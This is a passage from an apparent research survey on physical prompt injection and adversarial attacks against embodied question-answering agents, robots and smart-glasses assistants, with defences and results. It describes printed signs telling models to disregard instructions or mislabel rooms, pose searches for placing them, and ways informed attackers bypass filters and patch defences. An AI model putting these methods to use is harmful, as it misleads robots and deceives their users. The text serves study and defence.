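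$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{m} -\ln p_{j,b}$$

where $p_{j,b}$ is the probability that the reading model gives to the correct word at position $b$ in picture $j$. Lower scores are better. If the model gives each of ten words a probability of 0.9, the score is 1.05, and if it gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is 6.93.

Because the formula sums over the words instead of averaging them, it favours short texts as well as legible ones. It also measures only whether a model can read the text. Still, when Ling and colleagues tried 100 candidate texts on ten models, those with better scores tended to succeed more often.

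To choose a place, the attacker records $T$ frames and uses CLIP as a stand-in for the target model. CLIP divides each frame into patches and gives each patch an attention weight, which reflects how much the patch contributes to its summary of the image. The attacker averages the weights over the frames,

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t(s)$$

and puts the object where the average is highest, leaving out places that are unreachable or forbidden. In a test with a real scene, three places gave success rates of 70, 82 and 87 per cent, and the place with the most attention did best.

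However, each patch $s$ is fixed in the image, not in the room, so when the camera turns, the top left patch shows a different piece of wall in every frame. The average is therefore most useful when the camera stands still or moves straight ahead, and less useful for an EQA agent that keeps turning to look around.

In the Habitat simulator, the attack on question answering succeeded in 98 per cent of trials against GPT-4 Turbo and three early Gemini models, and in 95 per cent against GPT-4o. Four other models had rates between 73 and 76 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 32 per cent, which Ling and colleagues suggest was because it was worse at reading text in images. The models were given the views they answered questions about, so these rates do not account for the chance that an exploring agent would miss the sign.

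Success depended heavily on how large the text appeared. The table shows success rates in Habitat by how much of the image the object with the text fills, and for a camera 60 degrees off to the side.

| Model | 13% of image | 9% | 5% | 3% | 60° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 73% | 38% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 98% | 69% | 24% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 88% | 31% | 0% | 32% |
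| Gemini Pro | 98% | 98% | 39% | 13% | 65% |
| Gemini Flash | 98% | 98% | 36% | 12% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 93% | 69% | 17% | 0% | 12% |

An object's area in an image shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera. A bag that fills 13 per cent of the view from one metre fills only about 3 per cent from two metres, so one or two steps back can make a near-certain attack fail often. Tilting the text by 45 degrees also reduced the success rate to between 34 and 65 per cent, although ten volunteers still gave the tilted text the top rating for clarity.

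The researchers then put printed text in the path of a small ground vehicle. A vision-language model steered the vehicle by choosing moves such as "turn left" and "stop", so the task was navigation, not question answering. Across six models, the attack succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time overall. The success rate was 81 to 99 per cent with the text one metre away and 5 to 36 per cent at five metres. Darkness mattered less than distance, with success rates of 55 to 97 per cent at night.

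The attack on the vehicle succeeded 53 to 82 per cent of the time at 45 degrees, but only 3 to 31 per cent of the time at 60 degrees. These results support Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as robust to changes of viewpoint only at moderate angles. This limit may matter more for an EQA agent, which may pass a sign at an angle on its way to another room, than for a vehicle that drives towards the sign and soon sees it large and from the front.

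### PI3D: searching for a position and an orientation

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, search for a place in the room itself. Their attack, PI3D, puts text on an object such as a whiteboard and looks for its best pose $\Theta$, which consists of three coordinates for position and three angles for orientation. Each pose receives the score

$$J(\Theta) = Y(\Theta) - \lambda V(\Theta), \qquad V(\Theta) = 1 - \frac{S(\Theta)}{100}$$

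$Y$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. $S$ is a plausibility score from 0 to 100, given by a vision-language model (the critic) that checks whether the object floats, tilts unnaturally or has the wrong lighting. $V$ is the resulting penalty, which Li and Chen weight by $\lambda = 0.3$.

With this weight, a pose that works scores at least 0.7, however implausible it looks, and a pose that fails scores at most 0, so plausibility only decides between poses that work. PI3D sometimes estimates $Y$ instead of testing it to save queries to the critic, which makes the choice more gradual.

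For each placement, a vision-language model proposes four candidate poses. PI3D compares each with the poses in its memory. The similarity to a past pose $\Theta_i$ is

$$S_i(\Theta) = \exp\left(-\frac{d_p^2}{\sigma_p^2} - \frac{d_r^2}{\sigma_\theta^2}\right)$$

where $d_p$ is the distance between the two positions and $d_r$ the angle between the two orientations. The tolerances $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are 0.3 metres and 30 degrees. If the similarities add up to less than 0.2, the candidate counts as new and goes to the critic. Otherwise PI3D estimates its success and its penalty as averages of past results, weighted by similarity.

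Suppose the memory holds two whiteboards. One worked, and it is 0.15 metres from the candidate and faces the same way. The other failed, and it is 0.3 metres away and turned by 30 degrees. Their similarities to the candidate are $e^{-0.25} = 0.779$ and $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The sum is 0.914, well above the threshold, so PI3D does not query the critic. It estimates the chance of success as $0.779 / 0.914$, or about 0.85.

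The memory cut the average time per candidate by 28 to 30 per cent on a route that returned to the same areas. In a separate count, it reduced the number of queries per placement by much less, from 4 to between 3.78 and 3.98. The similarity score does not account for the camera's position, so a whiteboard that worked from the doorway may get a good estimate for a view from the window.

Li and Chen tested the attack in a virtual office, home and suburban street. The camera followed either a robot-like route of straight lines or a route recorded by a person, and the target model had to explain what each view showed. The injected text was an instruction to describe the scene as something else, such as a library. The table shows average success over the three scenes on the robot-like route.

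| Critic | Target | One suggested pose | Best of four random plausible poses | PI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 51.8% | 56.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | 55.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 41.0% | 61.5% |

The search helped most with the newest pair, where it nearly doubled the success rate of a single suggestion. In that test, GPT-5 only chose poses and was not a target. In the virtual home, the scene closest to EQA, success rates ranged from 44.1 to 66.9 per cent across the three pairs and two routes. Twelve people rated the realism of the search's placements on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.63, compared with 3.70 for single suggestions, so many of the signs probably still looked a little out of place.

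An explicit order to disregard earlier instructions succeeded in 66.9 per cent of cases. A welcome sign that merely implied that the place was a library succeeded in 44.6 per cent, but the model that rated plausibility scored it as more natural. The sign may be more worrying for EQA, because many EQA questions ask which room something is in and a false room sign contains no command that a filter could look for.

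In a real office, home and suburban neighbourhood, the attack succeeded in 55.8 per cent of images against GPT-4o mini and 52.3 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Instead of the full search, these tests used GPT-4o mini to describe a suitable place for the object, and a person put it there. GPT-4o mini was therefore used both to suggest placements and as a target, an overlap that the virtual tests avoided.

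The real-world test used 216 images, many of them blurred, cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of others. If every photograph had all five kinds of copy, there were only 36 originals. The home results also differed between the two targets: 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 56.0 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experiment is good evidence that printed text can work in real rooms, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

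### Newer models and smart glasses

Most of PPIA's target models date from 2024. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. They studied smart glasses that answer a wearer's questions, so the wearer, not an agent, decided where the camera went.

The attacker knows the type of scene but not the exact question. A language model writes texts of at most 15 words that suit the scene. The attacker tests them on digital pictures with likely questions and selects those that most affect the answers, whereas PPIA selects texts by legibility. The researchers then printed the best texts, placed them in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's glasses.

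Two of their six scenarios resemble EQA because the question has a correct answer in the surroundings. In one, the wearer asks for the direction of the exit, and in the other, whether the way is safe when there are stairs ahead. The table adds a third scenario, in which the text is meant to make the model refuse its task.

| Model | Wrong exit direction | Stairs called safe | Task refused |
|---|---|---|---|
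| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 61.5% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 61.5% | 30.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 23.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.8% | 19.2% | 0% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. Gemini 3 Flash resisted the texts about stairs and the orders to refuse, which had almost always worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gave the wrong exit direction more than twice as often. Small differences mean little, because most of the percentages are consistent with 26 photographs per scenario, which would make each photograph worth almost four percentage points.

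Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to mislead. Better reading could explain part of this, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku in the PPIA tests. But the Claude models are not small and resisted most of these attacks, so training must matter too.

Distance again affected attack success more than any other physical condition. Across all six scenarios, the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 66.7 per cent at one metre to 28.6 per cent at 2.5 metres. A camera angle of 45 degrees lowered it only from 61.2 to 51.8 per cent.

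Results for GPT-4o differed widely between two studies. At two metres, the text in front of the ground vehicle diverted the model in 91 per cent of trials, while the texts for smart glasses did so in 4.8 per cent. The vehicle's text addressed the model by name, and the studies also used different tasks, print and rules for counting a success.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested three models as planners for a sorting robot, giving them photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. More detailed commands did not protect the robot, and the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 21.3 to 41.2 per cent when the user spelled out the whole sorting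 rule.

### One reply, several verdicts

In the PPIA study, an attack succeeds if the reply contains a target word from the injected text. Li and Chen instead have a language model sort replies into four groups, depending on whether the model obeys the text, is misled by it, only mentions it, or is unaffected, and they count only the first two as successes. In the exit scenario of the smart-glasses study, Li and colleagues count a wrong direction as a success only if the model does not openly attribute it to the sign.

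Suppose an agent is in a living room and a sign tells it to call the room a library. The table shows the three rules applied to some invented replies.

| Reply | PPIA | PI3D | Smart glasses, exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a library." | success | success (obeys) | success |
| "A living room. A sign on the wall calls it a library." | success | failure (mentions) | failure |
| "According to the sign, this is a library." | success | success (obeys) | failure |
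| "A quiet reading room for borrowing books." | failure | success (misled) | depends on the judge |
| "A living room." | failure | failure (no effect) | failure |

PPIA's rule counts the second reply as a successful attack even though it answers an EQA question correctly, and does not count the fourth, which is wrong because of the sign. A target word can also appear for unrelated reasons. If the word is "stop", the ground vehicle may produce it during normal driving, since "stop" is one of its moves. How much such cases inflate PPIA's rates is unknown unless its replies are sorted.

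Samarakoon and colleagues judge an attack on the sorting robot only by whether the chosen object and basket match the attacker's aim. In 99.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. A rule that excludes replies that credit the note could therefore discard nearly all of these successes, even though the fruit would still be in the wrong basket.

The exclusion makes more sense when a person uses the reply than when a robot does. A person who hears that the exit is on the right "according to a handwritten note" can be suspicious of it, but a robot that passes the direction to its motors will turn right. Chang and colleagues use a different rule for plans. They count an attack as successful when the new plan is closer to the attacker's plan than to the user's, even if it doesn't carry out everything the attacker wanted.

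EQA already has a simpler measure, the fall in answer accuracy. As with altered textures, it needs a control, here the same scene with a harmless sign of the same size. Samarakoon and colleagues used a harmless note that wished the reader a nice day as their control. A study should also report how often the agent gives the attacker's chosen answer.

### Models that read point clouds

Attacks without text still work on models that can read, as the Tex3D textures did on robot arms. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu and Cheung (2026) attacked models that take a different kind of input, a point cloud, which is a set of points on an object's surface. The models, PointLLM and GPT4Point, describe the object in words. An encoder turns the points into features, and a language model turns the features into text.

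The attacks are white-box and move the points slightly. The vision attack aims at the encoder. If $f(x)$ stands for the features of the original cloud and $\delta$ for the shifts of its points, the untargeted version minimises the cosine similarity

$$\frac{f(x) \cdot f(x+\delta)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(x+\delta) \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The targeted version pulls the features towards those of another object, so that a chair, for example, looks like a lamp to the language model.

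The caption attack adjusts the input points to lower the probability of the correct description or raise the probability of one the attacker has chosen. Both attacks penalise visible distortion, and a smoothing step makes neighbouring points move together.

The table shows how often the models gave a wrong category, or the attacker's category, for objects from two collections, ModelNet40 and Objaverse.

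| Model and attack | Any wrong category, ModelNet40 | Any wrong category, Objaverse | Chosen category, ModelNet40 | Chosen category, Objaverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, vision | 85.4% | 91.4% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| PointLLM, caption | 82.6% | 69.7% | 12.1% | 13.4% |
| GPT4Point, vision | 92.9% | 93.7% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT4Point, caption | 91.7% | 78.2% | 17.1% | 20.8% |

The models may also misname some unaltered objects, which would raise the figures for wrong categories. In a captioning test, which has a clearer baseline, a language model scored each description from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the correct one. The vision attack reduced PointLLM's score from 46.6 to 26.4 and GPT4Point's from 48.4 to 9.9.

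Producing a chosen answer was much harder than producing any wrong answer. Liu and Cheung attributed much of the difficulty to the encoder. Without limits on distortion, caption attacks that moved points produced the chosen category in 16.0 to 23.9 per cent of cases. Changing the encoder's output directly raised the rate to between 48.9 and 84.5 per cent. Altered features can thus make the language model describe a false object, but moving points rarely produces those features. A written sign avoids this problem because the attacker can name the false object on it.

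The experiments provide little evidence of how the attack would affect an agent in a building. They used single objects, and in many models that take in whole rooms, gradients cannot flow from the answer back to the points. To move points, an attacker would also have to reshape a real object or interfere with a depth sensor. HFLEX-EQA has a depth camera, but it uses depth to build its map and gives its vision-language model ordinary images, which this attack does not change.

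### Signs along the route of an exploring agent

For the attack to succeed, an EQA agent must come across the sign, keep it in view and let it influence the answer. In the closest test of this sequence, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, put stickers in simulated homes where a household robot had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. Each sticker showed the name of that object.

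A sticker that names an object instead of giving an instruction can mislead a robot even without a reasoning model. The robot's detector draws a box around each object, and CLIP compares the image inside the box with the name of the target. Because CLIP learned to match images with text, a word printed in the image affects the match along with the object's appearance. CLIP can therefore mistake a bowl for a cup if a sticker beside it reads "cup". The robot stores the wrong label in a 3D map, where it remains after the sticker leaves the camera's view, and later picks up the wrong object.

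The attack succeeded in 67.8 per cent of 59 episodes, with a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 78 per cent. Iranmanesh and Liu selected these episodes from a set of 1,199. The robot often failed without any attack, so they kept only the episodes in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. They also added the CLIP step themselves, since the robot's original detector did not respond to text in this way. The study therefore shows how a false label can spread through a map, but it does not measure how common the weakness is in existing robots.

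No published study has tested such signs on a full EQA agent that explores before it answers. Differences between agents could weaken or strengthen the attack. For example, HFLEX-EQA passes the model only the few views of each room that best match the question, which might filter out a sign with a general instruction. A sign that names the object in the question might be selected more easily than a view of the object itself.

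*FAST-EQA* (2026) describes an agent that saves a set of views as it explores, then gives them all to GPT-4o and asks it to reason step by step. A misleading sign would then appear in only one or two of the views, while the others would show the room as it is. GPT-4o might notice the contradiction, or it might treat the sign as the most explicit evidence. The tests on single views cannot determine which it would do.

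A sign, like an altered object, could also end the search early, send the agent to the wrong room or leave a false entry in its memory. Of the 58 records of attacks on embodied agents in the security survey by Liu and colleagues, 29 concern perception and only 2 concern memory or other stored context.

FAST-EQA would be a convenient first target because it uses GPT-4o, the same model that PPIA diverted in 95 per cent of its Habitat questions. If the sign appeared in the final set of views in only 40 per cent of episodes and kept its full effect there, it would divert 38 per cent of the answers. Garg and colleagues showed that agents can answer correctly without finding the evidence, so a correct answer would not by itself mean that the agent had seen the sign and resisted it. An experimenter would therefore need to record whether the final views contained the sign.

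## Defences and how far they work

Adversarial training appears to be the only defence tested on an EQA agent under attack. The evidence on other defences comes from related work on face recognition, object detection, robot arms and smart glasses. Some of these defences change how a model learns. Others clean up the image, move the camera for another view, check what the agent has stored, or filter text.

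### Training on altered scenes

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct answers, to the training data. In simplified form, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L_\theta(x, y) + \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert < \epsilon} L_\theta(x', y) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a scene, $x'$ an altered version of it and $y$ the correct answer. $L_\theta$ is the training loss, which is high when the agent answers wrongly. The formula uses the worst alteration within the budget $\epsilon$, but in practice the agent trains on whatever alterations one attack finds.

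Liu and colleagues used their own attack for adversarial training. They trained PACMAN's navigation and answering modules for 300 passes through the data, with four clean scenes and four altered ones in each batch and the usual limit of 32 levels per pixel. They trained a second agent the same way, but with random noise instead of optimised textures. They then computed new textures against each trained agent and tested it with the same 110 questions, five houses and ten-action starts as in their comparison of noise with optimised textures. The accuracies in the table's first row come from that comparison.

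| Training | Accuracy, optimised textures | Accuracy, random noise | Final distance, optimised textures | Final distance, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.67% | 22.14% | 1.39 m | 1.20 m |
| With random noise | 8.49% | 32.90% | 1.32 m | 1.09 m |
| With optimised textures | 23.56% | 38.87% | 1.17 m | 1.01 m |

Under attack, the adversarially trained agent answered about 26 questions correctly and the ordinary agent about 6. The 95 per cent intervals for their accuracy are roughly 17 to 32 per cent and 2 to 11 per cent, so the improvement is probably real, even though the sample was only five houses. Training with random noise hardly helped against optimised textures. The agent trained on optimised textures also did best under random noise, although its lead there was only six or seven questions.

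The protection is partial. PACMAN answers 50.23 per cent of the full test set correctly from this distance in unaltered houses, so the training recovered about 40 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack. If useless images lowered PACMAN's accuracy as much as they lowered the answering module's in the Matterport3D experiment, PACMAN would score between 28 and 35 per cent here with such images. The trained agent scored slightly below that range, which suggests that the textures were still influencing some of its answers. Liu and colleagues list no results for the trained agents in unaltered houses, so the effect of the training on normal performance is unknown. They also trained and tested with the same kind of attack and the same limit, so it is unclear how the agent would perform against a conspicuous patch or a change of lighting.

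One defence is to broaden the training set. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *STRONG-VLA* with vision-language-action models that control robot arms. Their benchmark has 28 kinds of disturbance, of which 12 change the written instruction and 16 change the camera image, for example with noise, covered areas or a rotated frame. Each disturbance follows a fixed procedure, and none is optimised against the model.

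The training has two stages. In the first, the disturbances gradually become more severe, starting with text and moving on to images. The second uses only clean data. Xie and colleagues separate the stages because the model learns to attend to fine detail from clean data but to ignore some of it from disturbed data, so mixing the two gives it conflicting training signals. The table shows the share of tasks that OpenVLA completed. Disturbances labelled "new" were not used in training.

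| Training | Text, familiar | Text, new | Images, familiar | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.14% | 44.85% | 47.04% | 68.56% |
| Clean and disturbed data mixed | 65.57% | 52.70% | 51.13% | 67.44% |
| Two stages | 68.14% | 55.80% | 51.25% | 68.63% |

The training helped much more with text than with images, and the two-stage design added almost nothing for familiar images. The lack of improvement on new image disturbances is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because the test left little room for improvement. Those disturbances were noise that varied over time, and they lowered the original model's score by less than two percentage points compared with clean images.

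The trained model's performance depended heavily on the strength of the disturbance. It completed 65.0 per cent of tasks under Gaussian noise in the main benchmark, but only 1.0 per cent in a separate comparison. The noise in that comparison was evidently much stronger, because the original model completed only 0.8 per cent of tasks. A rival method that had trained on stronger noise completed 60.9 per cent. An EQA agent trained on changes of up to 32 levels might be just as exposed to an attacker who makes changes of up to 64.

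### Finding and removing patches

Another approach cleans the model's input without changing the model. A segmentation network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and the system removes them before the recogniser processes the image. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared several such methods on face recognition. In their tests, the attacker put patterned glasses on a 3D model of a face to pass as another person (impersonation) or to avoid recognition (dodging). The pattern covered 8 per cent of the image.

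One of the methods, PatchZero, used a segmentation network trained only on patches of random noise. It cut the success rate of impersonation from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent when the attacker had optimised the patterns pixel by pixel, but patterns produced by an image-generating network still succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time. Training the segmentation network on optimised patches lowered that rate to 19.1 per cent. The method therefore depends on training with patches that look like the attacker's.

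Removal also depends on the patch being small and the rest of the image containing enough information. If an attacker has altered a whole sofa and the system blanks it out, the agent loses one of its clues that the room is a living room. The agent could then answer wrongly because the system detected the attack and removed the sofa.

Certified defences try to guarantee that no patch below a certain size can change the output. Wang and colleagues describe a type that uses a convolutional network in which each feature depends on only a small window of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it touches. If the windows are $r$ pixels wide and start every $s$ pixels, a square patch $p$ pixels wide touches at most

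$$k = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil^2$$

of them. In a simple version of such a defence, each feature votes for an answer. A corrupted feature can at worst take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the gap is larger than $2k$, no patch of that size can change the result.

Suppose a frame of 224 by 224 pixels is covered by windows 17 pixels wide, one starting every 8 pixels. That makes 26 by 26, or 676, windows, and each casts one vote. In an unaltered frame, 400 votes go to "living room" and 276 to "bedroom", a gap of 124.

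| Patches in the frame | Votes they can corrupt | Gap needed | Answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 32 pixels wide | 36 | more than 72 | Yes |
| Two, 32 pixels wide | 72 | more than 144 | No |
| One, 96 pixels wide | 196 | more than 392 | No |

The designer has to assume a maximum size and number of patches in advance, but the size is hard to bound when the agent moves. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide from three metres away is about 96 pixels wide from one metre, so a guarantee that holds at the first distance may fail at the second. No guarantee of this kind covers an altered sofa that fills half the frame. A certificate for one image also does not cover the dozens of movement decisions that led the agent to that view. Wang and colleagues note that embodied navigation still lacks a systematic approach to verification.

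### Moving to get a better view

A patch that works from the front may fail from the side. Embodied active defence, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses this by having the agent choose new viewpoints before it settles on an answer. At each step, a perception model combines the current view $o_t$ with a running summary of earlier views, called the belief $b_{t-1}$. It outputs a prediction and a new belief, and a policy model uses the belief to choose the next camera movement:

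$$(\hat{y}_t, b_t) = f(o_t, b_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(b_t)$$

In theory, training pushes the policy towards the movement that most reduces uncertainty about the correct label $y$. The reduction is

$$H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the agent considers a sofa and a bed equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A view that leaves the odds unchanged gains nothing, whereas one that makes "sofa" 90 per cent likely lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. But uncertainty also falls when a patch makes the agent confident of a wrong label. Training uses the correct labels to discourage this, with patches of random noise standing in for real attacks.

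The agent takes up to four views. Wu and colleagues tested it against patches optimised for changes such as rotation and lighting, and against patches optimised over 3D viewpoints, which are harder for a defence based on movement to counter. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded as they added the parts of the defence.

| Defence | Patch optimised for rotation and lighting | Patch optimised over 3D viewpoints |
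|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.00% |
| Random extra views, ordinary recogniser | 5.05% | 76.77% |
| Random extra views, trained perception model | 18.62% | 30.77% |
| Trained perception and movement | 4.12% | 11.34% |
| The same, also trained with noise patches | 3.07% | 7.21% |

Extra views alone defeated most of the simpler patches but not those optimised over viewpoints. Learning how to combine the views helped most against the latter, and choosing the views well helped further. When there was no attack, accuracy was 90.45 per cent with the defence and 88.86 per cent without it.

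These results come from favourable conditions. The viewpoint-optimised patches covered only 15 degrees to either side and left most of each face unaltered. Liu and colleagues optimised their textures with cameras spread over 180 degrees and altered several objects at once, so an agent that walks around an altered object may just collect more misleading views. Their successful attack on Embodied Mask R-CNN, which also moves and combines views, supports this, although that agent had not been trained to resist attacks.

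The defence was also less effective in larger scenes. Wu and colleagues applied it to an object detector in 360 simulated street scenes with patches on billboards. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects. Three attacks lowered the score from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2, and the defence raised it to about 39.4, recovering roughly half the loss.

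Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 16 steps in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. They found that an agent that looks only one step ahead tends to return to viewpoints it has already seen, so the new version uses reinforcement learning to plan over the whole sequence. It no longer needs a differentiable renderer to train the movements. The results against viewpoint-optimised patches barely changed. Impersonation succeeded in 7.37 per cent of cases and dodging in 13.54 per cent, compared with 7.21 and 13.68 per cent for the original method.

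Choosing the movements takes only 1.6 per cent of the total computing time. The main burden for an EQA agent would be the views. Inspecting five objects with 4 to 16 views each would require 20 to 80 views, and each may require a query if a vision-language model interprets them. The simulated camera can also move to any permitted angle around its target, whereas a robot has to travel to each viewpoint and may be unable to reach some of them, for example behind a sofa that stands against a wall.

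### Checking memory against later views

An agent can also reconsider what it has stored. The error correction in *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* works when the agent has mistaken a mirror for a doorway, because the mirror looks different up close. An attacker who optimises a texture over many viewpoints is trying to make it fool the agent up close too.

A simple calculation shows the danger of relying on agreement between views. Suppose the agent labels an object by majority vote over three independent views, each misleading with probability $p$. The vote is wrong with probability

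$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Taking a majority vote across views reduces errors only if each view is more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one. With three independent views that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, voting lowers the error rate to about 10 per cent. If an attack raises each view's error rate to 80 per cent, voting increases the overall error rate to about 90 per cent.

Li and Chen tested a check of this kind against PI3D, their attack that places objects bearing text in the scene. The check compares consecutive frames to judge whether the object's position, size and orientation change naturally as the camera moves. If they do not, the system tells the model to ignore the text. The attack still succeeded in about half of cases, compared with nearly two thirds without the check. A real whiteboard with false writing on it would pass, because the check can establish only that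 the object exists, not that its text is true.

Comparing different kinds of evidence seems a more promising defence. For example, a sign that reads "library" conflicts with a room that has a television and a sofa but no bookshelves. Textures that only push the agent away from the correct answer may also produce conflicting errors, such as making a sofa look like a bed from one side and a table from the other. An attacker could respond by optimising all the objects to suggest the same wrong room. Nobody has tested whether an EQA agent's memory would detect either attack.

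### Handling written text

The simplest defence against injected text is to tell the model not to obey it. Li and Chen tried two such prompts on PI3D. They also tried a consistency check, which asks a model to look for geometric problems, such as floating text, and then warns against the object involved. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, including under this check.

| Defence | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
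|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Instruction to ignore orders in the image | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Instruction to find and disregard injected orders first | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Geometric check | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Consistency across views | 50.9% | 50.4% |

Every defence lowered the attacks' success rate, but none brought it much below 40 per cent. The geometric check worked best, though perhaps partly because objects in the simulation can float or tilt oddly. A sign hung on a real wall would not have these flaws, so the check may help less there.

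A fifth defence asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word if an image contained any instructions and otherwise to answer normally. The model missed every attack and gave the code word for 13.9 per cent of clean frames. Li and Chen suggest that the injected text overrode the request for the code word, which is a risk whenever the model under attack also acts as the detector. If false alarms were independent, an agent that answered from five clean views would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one.

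In their work on smart glasses, Li and colleagues check images with a separate filter, TaCo-Guard. It extracts the text from an image, and a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rates each piece from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs anything rated above 0.7 and passes the image on. Harmless signs should remain legible, so an agent can still answer questions about them.

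The filter worked much better than the prompts tested against PI3D, although the attacks and tasks differed. It reduced how often Qwen3-VL-235B gave wrong exit directions from 100 to 11.5 per cent, and how often it called stairs safe from 100 to 15.3 per cent. The highest remaining rate across all twelve models and six scenarios was 23.0 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4 in the stairs scenario. Li and colleagues say that the filter has little effect on normal use but warn that aggressive masking could remove useful information.

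The other defence works inside the model's image encoder. It compares the features of the original image with those of the blurred version and moves any that differ unusually strongly closer to the blurred version. In a preliminary test on exit directions, it lowered the attack's success rate from 34.6 to 7.6 per cent for Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8 per cent to zero for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, exactly the same results as the filter alone. The internal method also needs access to the encoder, and because it uses the filter's output as its reference, it is likely to miss what the filter misses.

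Both defences look for text that acts as an instruction, so they might give a low rating to a false room sign or a sticker with an object's name and leave it legible.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack was designed for a model without it. An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the optimisation. Patch removal makes this harder because it classifies each pixel as patch or not patch, a step whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers get around this by running the real step forwards and substituting a simpler one when they compute the gradient, much as Kato and colleagues' renderer does for rasterisation. One common version, backward pass differentiable approximation, computes the gradient as if the cleaning step returned the image unchanged.

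Yang and colleagues used this technique on a 3D object classifier, with patches covering 20 per cent of the object's bounding box. The table compares the technique with an ordinary attack that averages over transformations but ignores the defence.

| Defence | Ordinary attack succeeds | Informed attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.72% | 100% |
| PatchZero | 5.34% | 80.65% |
| Segment and Complete, another removal method | 9.53% | 57.01% |
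| Adversarial training with patches | 6.53% | 59.75% |
| DIFFender, another removal method | 54.71% | 45.08% |
| Active defence with 16 steps | 4.15% | 28.96% |

PatchZero seems nearly as good as active defence against the ordinary attack, but the informed attack succeeds against it four times in five. Active defence holds up best against the informed attack, though its failure rate also rises sevenfold.

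The result for DIFFender shows that an informed attack can be weak. Attackers who know the defence can fall back on the ordinary attack, so their true success rate is at least 54.71 per cent. The figure for active defence may also be too low, because Yang and colleagues list only the approximate attack on this task.

For face recognition, Wu and colleagues designed some patches to corrupt the agent's belief and others to keep its camera still, much like the stop attack on PACMAN. They also computed gradients through all four steps of an episode. This would normally take nearly 90 gigabytes of graphics memory, but they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, so they needed only a single consumer graphics card. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the strongest informed attacks succeeded in 9.38 per cent of impersonations and 22.11 per cent of dodging attempts against the original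 defence. Against the 16-step version, the figures were 7.37 and 14.43 per cent, which is the clearest advantage of the longer sequence.

Liu and colleagues also tested their adversarial training against an informed attacker, by recomputing the textures for the trained agent. The 23.56 per cent result is therefore more meaningful than one obtained with the old textures would have been, though a different type of attack might do more damage. A valid certificate's guarantee includes informed attackers, as long as the patches stay within its assumptions. STRONG-VLA was tested only against fixed disturbances.

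The defences against text attacks have not been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Li and Chen did not adapt PI3D to the defences they tried, and Li and colleagues describe theirs as prototypes that need further validation. An informed attack on TaCo-Guard would not be hard to set up, because its text reader and rating model are both public. The attacker could run each candidate text through the filter and print only those it leaves unblurred.
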